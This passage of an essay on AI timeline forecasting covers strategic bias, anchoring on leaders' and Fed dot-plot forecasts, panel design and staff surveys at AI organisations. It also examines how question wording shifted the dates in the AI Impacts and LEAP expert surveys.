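Apparent exaggeration can also have less strategic explanations. Eichler and Lähner's *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members' key macroeconomic forecasts* found that regional bank presidents' forecasts had a regional bias between 1992 and 2004. A president whose region is booming may sincerely expect higher inflation. Strategy may still play a part, since the bias was larger when presidents had no vote, and a region's economy doesn't depend on whether its president can vote. Clements's warning about false alarms also applies, because the forecasts furthest from the average tend to contain the largest honest mistakes, which pushes S above 0.5 even when nobody is exaggerating.

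AI researchers have similar reasons to choose a number for its effect. A researcher who wants more spending on safety might answer 2027 while believing 2030, and one who fears a government-imposed pause might answer 2040. Anonymity would make this easier. The organiser could ask which policies each panellist favours and check whether their answers correlate with their dates. A correlation would be hard to interpret, though, because someone who sincerely expects AGI in 2027 has good reason to want more spending on safety.

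### How the dots became an anchor

In *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, Engstrom (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, studied how the chart affects its readers. Engstrom first compared the dots with other forecasts of interest rates. At many horizons, the dots were more accurate than surveys of private forecasters, statistical models, and several market-based measures, so private forecasters are right to give them some weight.

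The Fed updates the dots only once a quarter, and news arrives in between. Engstrom tested whether private forecasters move away from the old dots quickly enough in response to that news. He checked whether the gap between a current private forecast and the previous quarter's dots predicted the forecast's later error, which it would not do if forecasters had used all the news properly.

A small calculation shows why. Let D be the old dot, E the best estimate given all the news, and w the weight that a forecaster still gives to the dot. Her forecast F is

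F = wD + (1 − w)E

so the best estimate differs from her forecast by

E − F = [w / (1 − w)] × (F − D)

Suppose a forecaster's old dot was 1%, the news now points to 3%, and she gives the old dot a weight of one quarter. Her new forecast is 2.5%, 1.5 points above the old dot. On average, the outcome will be half a point higher than her forecast, or a third of her revision. If the news had pointed down, her forecast would have been too high for the same reason. Anyone who knew her old dot could therefore predict the direction of her error.

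Engstrom found this pattern in surveys of private forecasters and, more weakly, in market prices. It remained after he accounted for economic conditions and the extra return that investors demand for risk. The survey forecasts were also somewhat slow to adjust, since their errors were related to the consensus's previous revisions. The link with the old dots was in addition to this.

He gives the example of 2022. In December 2021 the median dot implied that interest rates would rise gradually, to about 0.9% by the end of 2022. Inflation data soon pointed to much faster increases, but survey forecasts and market prices moved away from the December dots only slowly. The Fed's rate ended the year at about 4.4%.

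The Chicago Fed's *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026) used data from 2015 to 2026 and found that when the median dot was 0.25 percentage points higher than expected, market expectations rose by only about 0.05 points that day. Over the next two quarters or so, they rose to about 0.18 points above where they had started. Markets thus seem to underreact to new dots, whereas Engstrom found that forecasters give too much weight to old ones.

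Both could be true if people are slow to accept a new number and then slow to abandon it. But the evidence on markets is fairly weak in both studies. The Chicago Fed's estimates of the later movement are very uncertain, and Engstrom's clearest results are for surveys. Anchoring is a natural explanation for the persistent pattern he found in errors, but he didn't run an experiment in which some forecasters never saw the dots.

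A chart of AI timelines could have the same effect on its readers, including the panellists who made it. Suppose the panel publishes a median of 2035 in the spring, and by autumn the evidence would lead a careful forecaster to 2029. If she still gives the old median a quarter of the weight, she will answer 2030.5. The whole panel may err in the same direction, even though the chart was meant to show independent views.

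AI charts can also go out of date very quickly. A chart of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts would have been badly out of date by mid-November, after METR's report. An organiser should print the date the answers came in as well as the publication date. Panellists should give their next private estimates before looking at the old chart again.

Dot-plot forecasts of AGI's arrival also deserve less trust than the Fed's. The officials who place the Fed's dots later set the interest rate, which gives them an advantage in predicting it. The board member's 25 researchers can influence when AGI arrives but can't decide it.

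### A dot plot of AI dates

Suppose that 15 of the 25 researchers have answered so far, with these median years: 2027, 2027, 2028, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2038, 2040, 2045, 2060 and never. Grouped into five-year periods, they look like this:

| Median year | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | ● ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| 2031–2035 | ● ● ● |
| 2036–2040 | ● ● |
| 2041–2045 | ● |
| 2046–2050 | |
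| 2051–2055 | |
| 2056–2060 | ● |
| Never | ● |

The panel's median is 2031, the eighth of the 15 answers. Only one person gave that year. Seven gave earlier dates, five of them 2027 or 2028, and the four latest answers range from 2040 to never. A company that planned for 2031 would be late if the earlier dates are right and perhaps decades early if one of the latest four is.

The median would still be 2031 if the seven earliest forecasters had all said 2027 and the seven latest had all said never. It would also be 2031 if all 15 had answered between 2030 and 2032. The board member would want to treat those panels very differently.

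The dots can mislead her too. Five of the 15 have a median year of 2028 or earlier, but this doesn't mean that the panel puts a one-third chance on AGI by 2028. Ines, whose dot is at 2035, puts a 10% chance on AGI by 2028, and others with later dots may also give it some chance. Three dots are exactly on the chief executive's public date, and the chart doesn't show whether those researchers worked it out for themselves.

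**Ranges.** The organiser could draw a line through each dot from the person's 10% year to their 90% year. Ines's line would run from 2028 to 2070 and pass over the medians of 11 of her 14 colleagues. She disagrees with the colleague whose median is 2028 less than their dots suggest, since she thinks an early date is possible. If his line ran only from 2027 to 2030, he would think her median year very unlikely, and the board member would know whom to question. Fifteen overlapping lines would be unreadable, so each person needs a separate row. An unusual range can identify someone, as an unusual dot can.

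A respondent whose probability of AGI never reaches 50% has no median year, but might still put 40% on AGI by 2040. "Below 50% at any date" would therefore be a better label than "never" for such respondents. People who skipped the question belong in a separate category. Gordon and Helmer's result for computers as the most significant intelligence on earth is hard to interpret partly because it combines "never" with missing dates.

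Leaving out the "never" answer would move the median only from 2031 to 2030.5. The mean depends much more on how the organiser treats that answer. It is about 2034 if she drops it, 2039 if she counts it as 2100, and 2045 if she counts it as 2200.

An organiser could avoid the problem by copying the Fed's layout more closely. The chart would have a column for each of several fixed dates, with the panellists' probabilities on the vertical axis. Ines would have a dot at 10% in the column for 2028 and another at 50% in the column for 2035. Every panellist would have a dot in every column, including the one who answered "never".

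On an ordinary axis from 2027 to 2060, the eight earliest dots would share about an eighth of the width. On a logarithmic axis that counts years from the end of 2026, they would take up nearly half the width, because going from one year away to two takes as much room as going from ten to twenty. But the one-year difference between 2027 and 2028 would look larger than the fifteen-year difference between 2045 and 2060. The dots would also shift from one wave to the next even if nobody changed their answer, because a date such as 2031 gets closer every year. An ordinary axis up to 2045, with separate boxes for later dates and for people with no median year, would be easier to read and to compare with the next wave.

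### FutureSearch's chart of named forecasters

Unlike an anonymous survey, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) names every forecaster. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools, charted the median dates and approximate ranges of 13 people, the forecasting site Metaculus, and itself. The people include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and the heads of two AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The chart covers four points in time, from about 2023 to April 2026.

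Labeling the dots with names lets readers follow each forecaster, which the Fed's chart doesn't allow. From 2023 to 2025, most of the forecasters moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Several, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Amodei, then moved to later dates during 2025, while only one moved to an earlier date. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. If the dots had been unnamed, readers would have seen the overall distribution shift but not how many people had reversed direction.

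FutureSearch also says that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because if they can, they should revise now. Engstrom's test uses the same principle. The shared swings in the chart might mean that forecasters were slow to react, but they could equally be due to a run of surprising news or to forecasters watching each other.

The chart has weaknesses that an anonymous panel could avoid. It includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts with ranges, and they may differ from researchers who don't publish forecasts. They also knew that readers would see their names, which gave them incentives to conform or to stand out. The chart defines its milestone as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and FutureSearch admits that applying this definition to some of the forecasters is a stretch.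 The organiser of a panel can give everyone the same definition before they answer.

AI companies do not appear to publish dot plots of their own researchers' forecasts. Anthropic's August 2026 poll came closest, but it reported the share of staff who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (91%), not the year each of them expected it or how sure they were.

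## Measuring and reducing the pull of a leader's forecast

The forecasters Engstrom studied had a good reason to start from the Fed's dots, which were often more accurate than other forecasts. But people are also influenced by irrelevant numbers. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, showed this with a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They spun the wheel in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

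The basic finding has replicated well. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) put four such questions, including the height of Mount Everest, to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They first showed people a number that was clearly too high or too low, and the answers shifted toward it on all four questions. But the researchers chose those numbers instead of spinning a wheel, so respondents might reasonably have taken them as hints. Results for openly arbitrary numbers are more mixed. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated a well-known experiment in which an arbitrary price changed how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. They found a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

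An initial number can sway even experts working in their own field. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents inspect a house and read an information packet, and varied the asking price given in the packet. The gap between the agents' valuations was about 41% of the gap between the asking prices, compared with 48% for business students. Few of the agents mentioned relying on the asking price.

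Unlike an asking price, a dice roll contains no useful information. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those whose dice totaled 9 gave an average of 7.8 months, compared with 5.3 months for those whose dice totaled 3.

Campbell and Sharpe (2009) similarly found that professional economists forecasting monthly US statistics stayed too close to the figures for recent months. Plous (1989) studied estimates of the chance of nuclear war, which, like AGI, had no track record. People who were first asked whether the chance was above or below 1% then gave lower probabilities than people who were first asked about 90%.

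### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a simple measure of how strongly anchors affect a group:

anchoring index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference, and 1 if the two medians are as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of about 0.49 across 15 questions they asked students.

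Suppose an organiser randomly splits a panel in two. Just before asking for a median year for AGI, she reminds the first half that one forecaster has said 2028 and reminds the second half that a different forecaster has said 2045. The first half's median answer is 2033 and the second half's is 2040. The index is (2040 − 2033) / (2045 − 2028) = 7/17, or about 0.41.

If everyone gives a weight w to the date they have just seen and 1 − w to their own view, the two medians differ by w times the gap between the anchors, so the index equals w. An index of 0.41 is therefore close to the 40% weight on the chief executive in the earlier example.

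The index doesn't show which of the two dates had more influence. To find out, the organiser needs a third group that gets no reminder. If that group's median is 2036, the reminder of 2028 moved the median three of the eight years toward 2028 (0.38), and the reminder of 2045 moved it four of the nine years toward 2045 (0.44).

The third group and the group that the organiser reminded of 2045 have probably also read about 2028 in the news. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of a fresh reminder, which may be much smaller than the total effect of a date people have been hearing for a year.

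An index above zero doesn't necessarily show bias either. Someone who learns for the first time that a well-informed forecaster expects AGI in 2045 perhaps ought to revise their own forecast. The organiser can reduce this problem by using two forecasts that the panel already knows. Reminding panellists of them adds almost no information, so a large shift is hard to justify as learning.

She should also attribute both dates the same way. If she names the chief executive beside 2028 and nobody beside 2045, she can't separate the effect of the date from the effect of the name. To measure the name's effect, she could show everyone 2028 and tell only half of them who said it.

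### How large a panel the test needs

With 25 people, the board member would learn almost nothing from this experiment. Suppose answers within each half have a standard deviation of 10 years and roughly follow a bell curve. The standard error of a median is then about 1.25 × 10 / √n, where n is the number of people in that half. For halves of 12 and 13, the standard error of the difference between the medians is about 5 years. A measured gap of 7 years would have a 95% range from about −3 to 17 years, so the index could be anything from slightly below 0 to nearly 1.

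| Aim | People needed if answers have a spread of 10 years | If the spread is 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 years | about 100 | about 400 |
| An index accurate to within 0.1 either way | about 835 | about 3,300 |

A company with 1,300 willing respondents could do this properly. With a small panel, the organiser can get a more precise result from the same people by asking for a private estimate first, showing each half its date, and then asking again. Most of the spread in estimates comes from lasting differences between people, which cancel when the organiser looks only at how far each person moved. If those movements have a standard deviation of 4 years, the difference between the two halves' average movements has a standard error of 1.6 years with 25 people.

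The drawback is that someone who has just written down 2035 may stick to it, so this version probably underestimates how far a date would move people who hadn't already given their own.

### Remedies

An estimate that an expert gives privately before a meeting can't reflect anything colleagues say in it. It is less clear how much giving that estimate protects the expert's later ones from their influence. People who already have an estimate usually move only part of the way toward an adviser's, about 39% on average in a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues (2022).

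Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) compared people who made an estimate before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw the advice first gave fewer answers close to it, because they treated it as a starting point and moved away from it. A forecast date on the first page of a survey might therefore push some researchers' answers away from that date and pull others closer, and in both cases the answers would depend on it.

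**The leader answers last, or on the same form.** Flowers (1977) had leaders of laboratory teams either state their preferred solution early or wait until others had spoken. Teams whose leaders waited proposed more solutions and brought up more facts. This supports asking the chief executive to speak last, although the experiment measured the discussion, not forecast accuracy.

Having the leader answer on the same anonymous form as everyone else reduces the pull further, because the leader's forecast becomes one answer among many. If 25 others have answered, adding the leader's forecast can move the median at most halfway to the next answer above or below it.

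Metaculus hides the community's forecast on a new question for a time, so the first people to answer can't copy it. A survey organiser can do the same by showing each panellist the summary only after they have answered. This works well for a number that exists only inside the survey, but much less well for one that panellists can look up. Anyone who joins a public question after the reveal will also see the community's forecast before answering.

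**Considering the opposite** has the most direct experimental support of these remedies. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked 60 German car experts to value a ten-year-old car, after mentioning a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. When they also asked for reasons that price might be wrong, the gap between the two groups' valuations shrank by roughly two thirds.

Simply warning people seems to do much less. Wilson and colleagues (1996) told participants that a number might influence them, and it still did.

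If the organiser asks only why 2028 might be too early, she herself pushes the panel toward later dates. She could instead ask everyone for two reasons why AGI might come well before their own date and two why it might come well after. Asking for ten reasons would be a mistake, because Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who struggled to list many alternatives took the difficulty as a sign that their first view was right.

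**Showing several conflicting forecasts** is the least certain remedy, because its effect depends on which forecasts the organiser picks. Suppose Ines's own view is 2035, and she gives 40% weight to the average of the forecasts she sees. If she sees only 2028, she answers 2032. If she sees 2028, 2035 and 2050, she answers 2036. If she sees 2028, 2030 and 2032, she answers 2033. The organiser's list also pulls everyone who sees it toward the same dates, as the leader's forecast did, so their errors are still partly shared.

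She could avoid this by giving each panellist a different forecast, drawn at random from a long list. Each person might still anchor, but in different directions, so much of the effect would average out.

### A date everyone already knows

All of these remedies control what panellists see during the survey, but the panellists had heard the chief executive's forecast of 2028 before it began. Mussweiler (2001) found that an anchor still had an effect a week after people had seen it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) found that even judges, who often have to disregard what they have heard, were influenced by a plaintiff's demand that they had learned of in settlement talks and should have ignored.

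Considering the opposite is the remedy most likely to help with a familiar date, because it targets the panellist's reasoning. But it only reduced the effect in the car experiment, where the experts had heard the price moments earlier. It may help less with a researcher who has already planned projects, chosen a job and argued with friends based on a 2028 forecast.

After collecting the private estimates, the organiser can ask which public forecasts each expert could recall while answering. Asking beforehand would remind them of those forecasts. If experts who recall a leader's 2028 forecast give earlier dates than those who don't, anchoring is one explanation, but people who expect AGI soon may also pay more attention to forecasts that agree with them.

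### What AI organisations have asked their staff

In March 2025, when Anthropic announced its submission to the White House's science office, it gave an official forecast: it expected powerful AI, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. As Redwood Research points out, the announcement made a stronger claim than its sources. The submission itself said such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The announcement also cited an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which had said they could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. An employee who remembers only "early 2027" would miss these qualifications.

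Anthropic's staff may not share the company's official forecast. A writer at Redwood Research knew of only two people there, Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, whose own timelines were this short, though many of their colleagues expected powerful AI only somewhat later. He proposed counting the forecast as clearly wrong if AI could not do things like automate AI research by the start of July 2027, so by that test it is too early to judge.

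Anthropic's August 2026 staff poll gives a rough check. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that just over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. NDTV reports that staff overall expected 75%. Someone who expected powerful AI by early 2027 would presumably answer close to 100% for 2030. Many staff therefore seem to expect slower progress than the official date implies, although some may have been thinking of work that legally or physically needs a person.

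Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, polled its staff in April 2023 (Conjecture, 2023). Of 23 respondents, 18 gave a date for AGI. The survey used a Metaculus question, and respondents set their forecasts with the site's sliders. The Metaculus community's forecast was then 2031, and Maris Sala, who ran the survey, thought this date had probably anchored respondents.

All 18 median years fell between 2027 and 2035, which fits that explanation. But the most common answers were not 2031 but 2030 and 2035, round numbers that people might choose anyway. Conjecture's staff may also have agreed before they saw the question, since people who join a company to prevent an AI catastrophe are likely to think AGI is close. Their median probability that uncontrolled AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 70%. The survey had no comparison group that never saw the Metaculus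 forecast, so nobody can tell how much the forecast changed the answers.

**METR.** Nikola Jurkovic, then an intern at METR, informally polled people there and reported that more than half of METR's employees had a median year for AGI before the end of 2030. He defined AGI as the ability to automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. His best guess was that around 80% of employees had a median before 2030, but he called the method not very robust and chose the weaker statement to avoid sounding overconfident. He reported only how the answers compared with 2030, so readers can't tell whether they cluster near a leader's date.

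A later survey suggests that an organisation's own findings can influence its staff much as a leader's forecast does. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, and METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR thinks they may have had in mind its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The staff may have anchored on a famous result, or they may have been correcting for a known error, which would be right if the research applies to them.

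A system card is a company's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 both list an internal staff survey among the tests. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the staff who used the models most heavily.

In February 2026, Anthropic deliberately widened the group it surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6. The 16 technical staff included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Power users know a model's abilities best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate. The main question was whether it was more likely than not that better tools could turn the model into a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

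Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. The organisers then contacted the other five. Anthropic reports that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card gives the final result as none out of 16.

The organisers could contact those five, so at least this part of the employer knew who had said what. They had a sensible reason to check, because several of the five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with a yes, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help.

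But Anthropic doesn't describe a similar check on the eleven who had said "unlikely". Some of them might also have misread the threshold or changed their minds. Questioning only the people on one side can move the count in only one direction, even if every conversation is friendly.

METR, which reviewed the survey, thought staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It would have been more accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer.

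The form's main question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which showed staff what the company expected. METR thought this might anchor them toward understating the model's capabilities.

However, the staff disagreed about how much the model raised their own productivity, with estimates ranging from 30% to 700%. So answers can differ widely even when respondents are identifiable, at least on a question for which the company had no preferred number.

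Outsiders objected to how much weight Anthropic gave the views of so few employees. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed that the company had released the model based on a staff survey once its usual tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the survey.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff about how they used Claude. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, began by asking for the respondent's name. It also asked how much of their work they would be able to hand over to Claude in a year's time. In its write-up, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic warned that staff might have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their answers were not anonymous, and recommended that future research collect answers anonymously.

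### When the leader knows more

An organiser who treats every move toward the leader's forecast as bias may discard the best evidence available. A chief executive may know things that a researcher on the safety team does not, such as how many chips the company has ordered, how an unreleased model is performing, and which projects will lose their funding.

Leaders' private beliefs may also differ from their public statements. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear privately. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior staff were generally more concerned. Both were talking about AI's dangers rather than its timelines, and senior staff may differ from others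 in their commitment to the company's outlook as well as in their access to information. Still, a chief executive's confidential answer could be more informative than the public one.

A leader's forecast is especially valuable when the panel's members share a mistake that the leader doesn't make. In the earlier example, 25 forecasters whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 produced an average with a typical error of 5.7 years. Suppose a leader's forecast has a typical error of 5 years, independent of the panel's. The best combination weights each forecast by one over the square of its typical error, which gives the leader's forecast 57% of the weight. The board member's estimate would then have a typical error of 3.8 years, compared with 5.7 years if the board member ignored the leader.

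A chief executive who reads the same internal reports as the panel will share some of its errors, so the gain will be smaller. The board member also has to judge how accurate the leader is, usually from very few results. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research thought this had not come true by the autumn, though AI was by then probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed. A forecast that was too early but right about the direction gives some reason both to listen to Amodei and to add time to his dates, but it is weak evidence of how accurate he would be ten years out.

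### Keeping the estimates from before and after

The board member can use the leader's information without losing the panel's, provided that the organiser records each stage separately. The chief executive first fills in the same form as everyone else, without seeing the panel's answers, and writes down reasons. The panellists then give three estimates: one before seeing any of this, one after reading the chief executive's reasons with the dates removed, and one after seeing the chief executive's full forecast. The organiser keeps all three under each person's code. For five of the panellists, the record might look like this:

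| Code | Private estimate | After the leader's reasons | After the leader's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4817 (Ines) | 2035 | 2033 | 2032 |
| 2264 | 2030 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 9051 | 2033 | 2032 | 2030 |
| 3378 | 2040 | 2036 | 2036 |
| 7120 | 2050 | 2050 | 2042 |
| Median | 2035 | 2033 | 2032 |

The five panellists moved their estimates by a total of seven years in response to the reasons and twelve in response to the leader's forecast. Most of the twelve came from panellist 7120, who found nothing convincing in the reasons but moved eight years on seeing the forecast. Panellist 3378 moved four years after reading the reasons and did not move after seeing the forecast. The median alone makes the panel look mostly persuaded by argument, because it moved two years after the reasons and only one more after the forecast.

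The organiser should ask participant 7120 why. The participant might have deferred to the chief executive, or might have learned something from the forecast that the reasons had left out, such as the chief executive's great confidence about the next two years. If several people give the second explanation, the reasons were incomplete and the organiser should ask the chief executive for more.

If the board member wants to combine the panel's forecasts with the chief executive's, she should start from the private estimates and add the chief executive's forecast once, with whatever weight she thinks it deserves. Starting from the last column would count that forecast twice. If the chief executive's reasons contained real news, such as a delayed data centre, the middle column may be the better starting point, because it includes the news but not the chief executive's number. She should still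 keep the private estimates for later scoring, because only they can show whether the panel would have done better without hearing from the chief executive.

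## How question wording and answer forms move forecasts

Even if an organiser keeps the chief executive's date off the form, other numbers on the form can anchor the panel. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues showed this in 1985 by asking German adults how many hours of television they watched a day. One group chose from a list that ended with "more than two and a half hours". The other group's list began with "up to two and a half hours" and ended with "more than four and a half". In the first group, 16% said they watched more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second.

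No leader or colleague had suggested a figure. The respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the list was how much television ordinary people watch, and placed themselves near it. The options and wording could matter more when researchers give a date for AGI, because they have nothing to remember, whereas people have some memory of their own television habits.

### Asking for a probability or a year

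Surveys commonly ask about timing in two ways. In a fixed-years question, the organiser picks the dates and the expert gives a probability for each, such as the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. In a fixed-probabilities question, the organiser picks the probabilities and the expert gives the year in which each is reached.

Someone with settled beliefs should give the same curve in both forms. Ines gives 2028, 2035 and 2070 as her 10%, 50% and 90% years. If her probability rises steadily between those years, she should answer 51% when the organiser asks about 2036 and 63% when the organiser asks about 2046.

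Grace and colleagues tested whether AI researchers are this consistent. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 they randomly assigned each respondent one of the two forms for the whole survey. The fixed-years group gave probabilities for three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other group gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

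The fixed-years answers put the 50% point in 2057, 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities answers put it in 2040, 17 years away. Most people quote 2047, which combines the two. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The experiment doesn't show why the two forms produced different forecasts. The dates on the form may have worked like the list of television hours, with unsure respondents giving a low probability for the first date, a middling one for the second and a high one for the third. The other form has its own problem, because respondents who must name the year when HLMI will be 90% likely may assume that such a year exists.

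Respondents also favor round numbers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median times until machines could do every occupation were 50, 100 and 200 years for the three probabilities. These figures look more like ways of saying "a long time" than the results of a calculation.

Switching forms between waves could create a false trend. In the 2023 survey, fixed probabilities gave a date 17 years earlier than fixed years did, a bigger difference than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts avoided this problem by using both forms each time. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37, so the researchers' expectations do seem to have changed.

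### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked about HLMI in all four waves of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It drew respondents from two conferences for the 2016 and 2022 waves, and from six conferences and journals since 2023. Almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those in the two earlier surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Each respondent gets a random selection of topics, which keeps the survey short.

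The latest survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 survey's dates below come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
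| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast HLMI date moved 19 years earlier over eight years of AI progress, but within the 2024 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date 56 years later. Wording can also change the apparent direction of the trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 28 years later.

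The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In 2024, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Those researchers are the most likely to have seen unreleased models.

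Low response rates matter less if respondents and non-respondents have the same views. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject in the invitation, to avoid hearing only from people with strong views on AI's future. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. This suggests that self-selection was limited, but it also means that most answers came from people without a settled view, who are probably easier to sway with wording.

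### Why tasks and occupations give such different dates

The gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of people can't explain the gap. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey gives no firm explanation, but suggests that the different definitions and questions may contribute.

Grace and colleagues had earlier pointed to two differences. First, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Suppose Ines thinks there is a 20% chance that some disaster will prevent AGI for good, but her usual dates ignore this. To include it, she has to multiply all her probabilities by 0.8. She then reaches 50% when her original curve reaches 62.5%, in about 2046 instead of 2035. This 11-year delay is about a fifth of the gap.

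Second, people asked when all occupations would be automated had just answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question, while people asked about HLMI may have been picturing typical tasks.

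If this is the reason, the later date isn't necessarily worse. Machines can do all occupations only when they can do the last one, so it makes sense to think about that occupation first. AI Impacts could test this explanation by giving some respondents the main question first.

Respondents may also have misread the question. Both versions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but the word "occupation" may still have made them think of employers replacing their staff, which takes longer than building the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, makes this mistake when it states that the occupations date requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents hurrying through a survey could easily have made the same mistake.

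A third method gave a date close to the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 years from 2023, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for all occupations. This makes the occupations date look like the outlier, although the calculation doesn't account for acceleration and covers one area at a time. AI Impacts has also published a reanalysis that combines the answers about tasks and occupations into a single curve, but it doesn't show which question people understood as intended.

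Small changes in wording don't always affect the answers. Grace and colleagues asked about human extinction from AI in several ways, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats such comparisons as a check on the survey's robustness. The extinction result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the date forecasts are robust, and those failed the same check.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

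LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, had trouble with a question that offered three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It could also resolve most customer complaints and book a family holiday, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. The moderate and rapid scenarios went further, and in the rapid one AI wrote prize-worthy novels and developed new cures for cancer.

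In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario described AGI or something close to it. Someone who expected almost no progress had no option to choose. Bouchard argued that the three scenarios could therefore anchor everyone's idea of what was normal. Participants gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, leaving about half for moderate progress. This is consistent with the television experiment, but also with moderate progress being the most sensible forecast.

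Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied that participants had to pick the scenario that *best* matched the world, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Murphy thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey and lowered the quality of answers. Other questions in the survey allowed for very little progress, and some people had even complained that the slow scenario had already happened.

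Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, added that respondents gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them evidently did not think it set an implausibly high bar. Tereick later agreed that the question could have included an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

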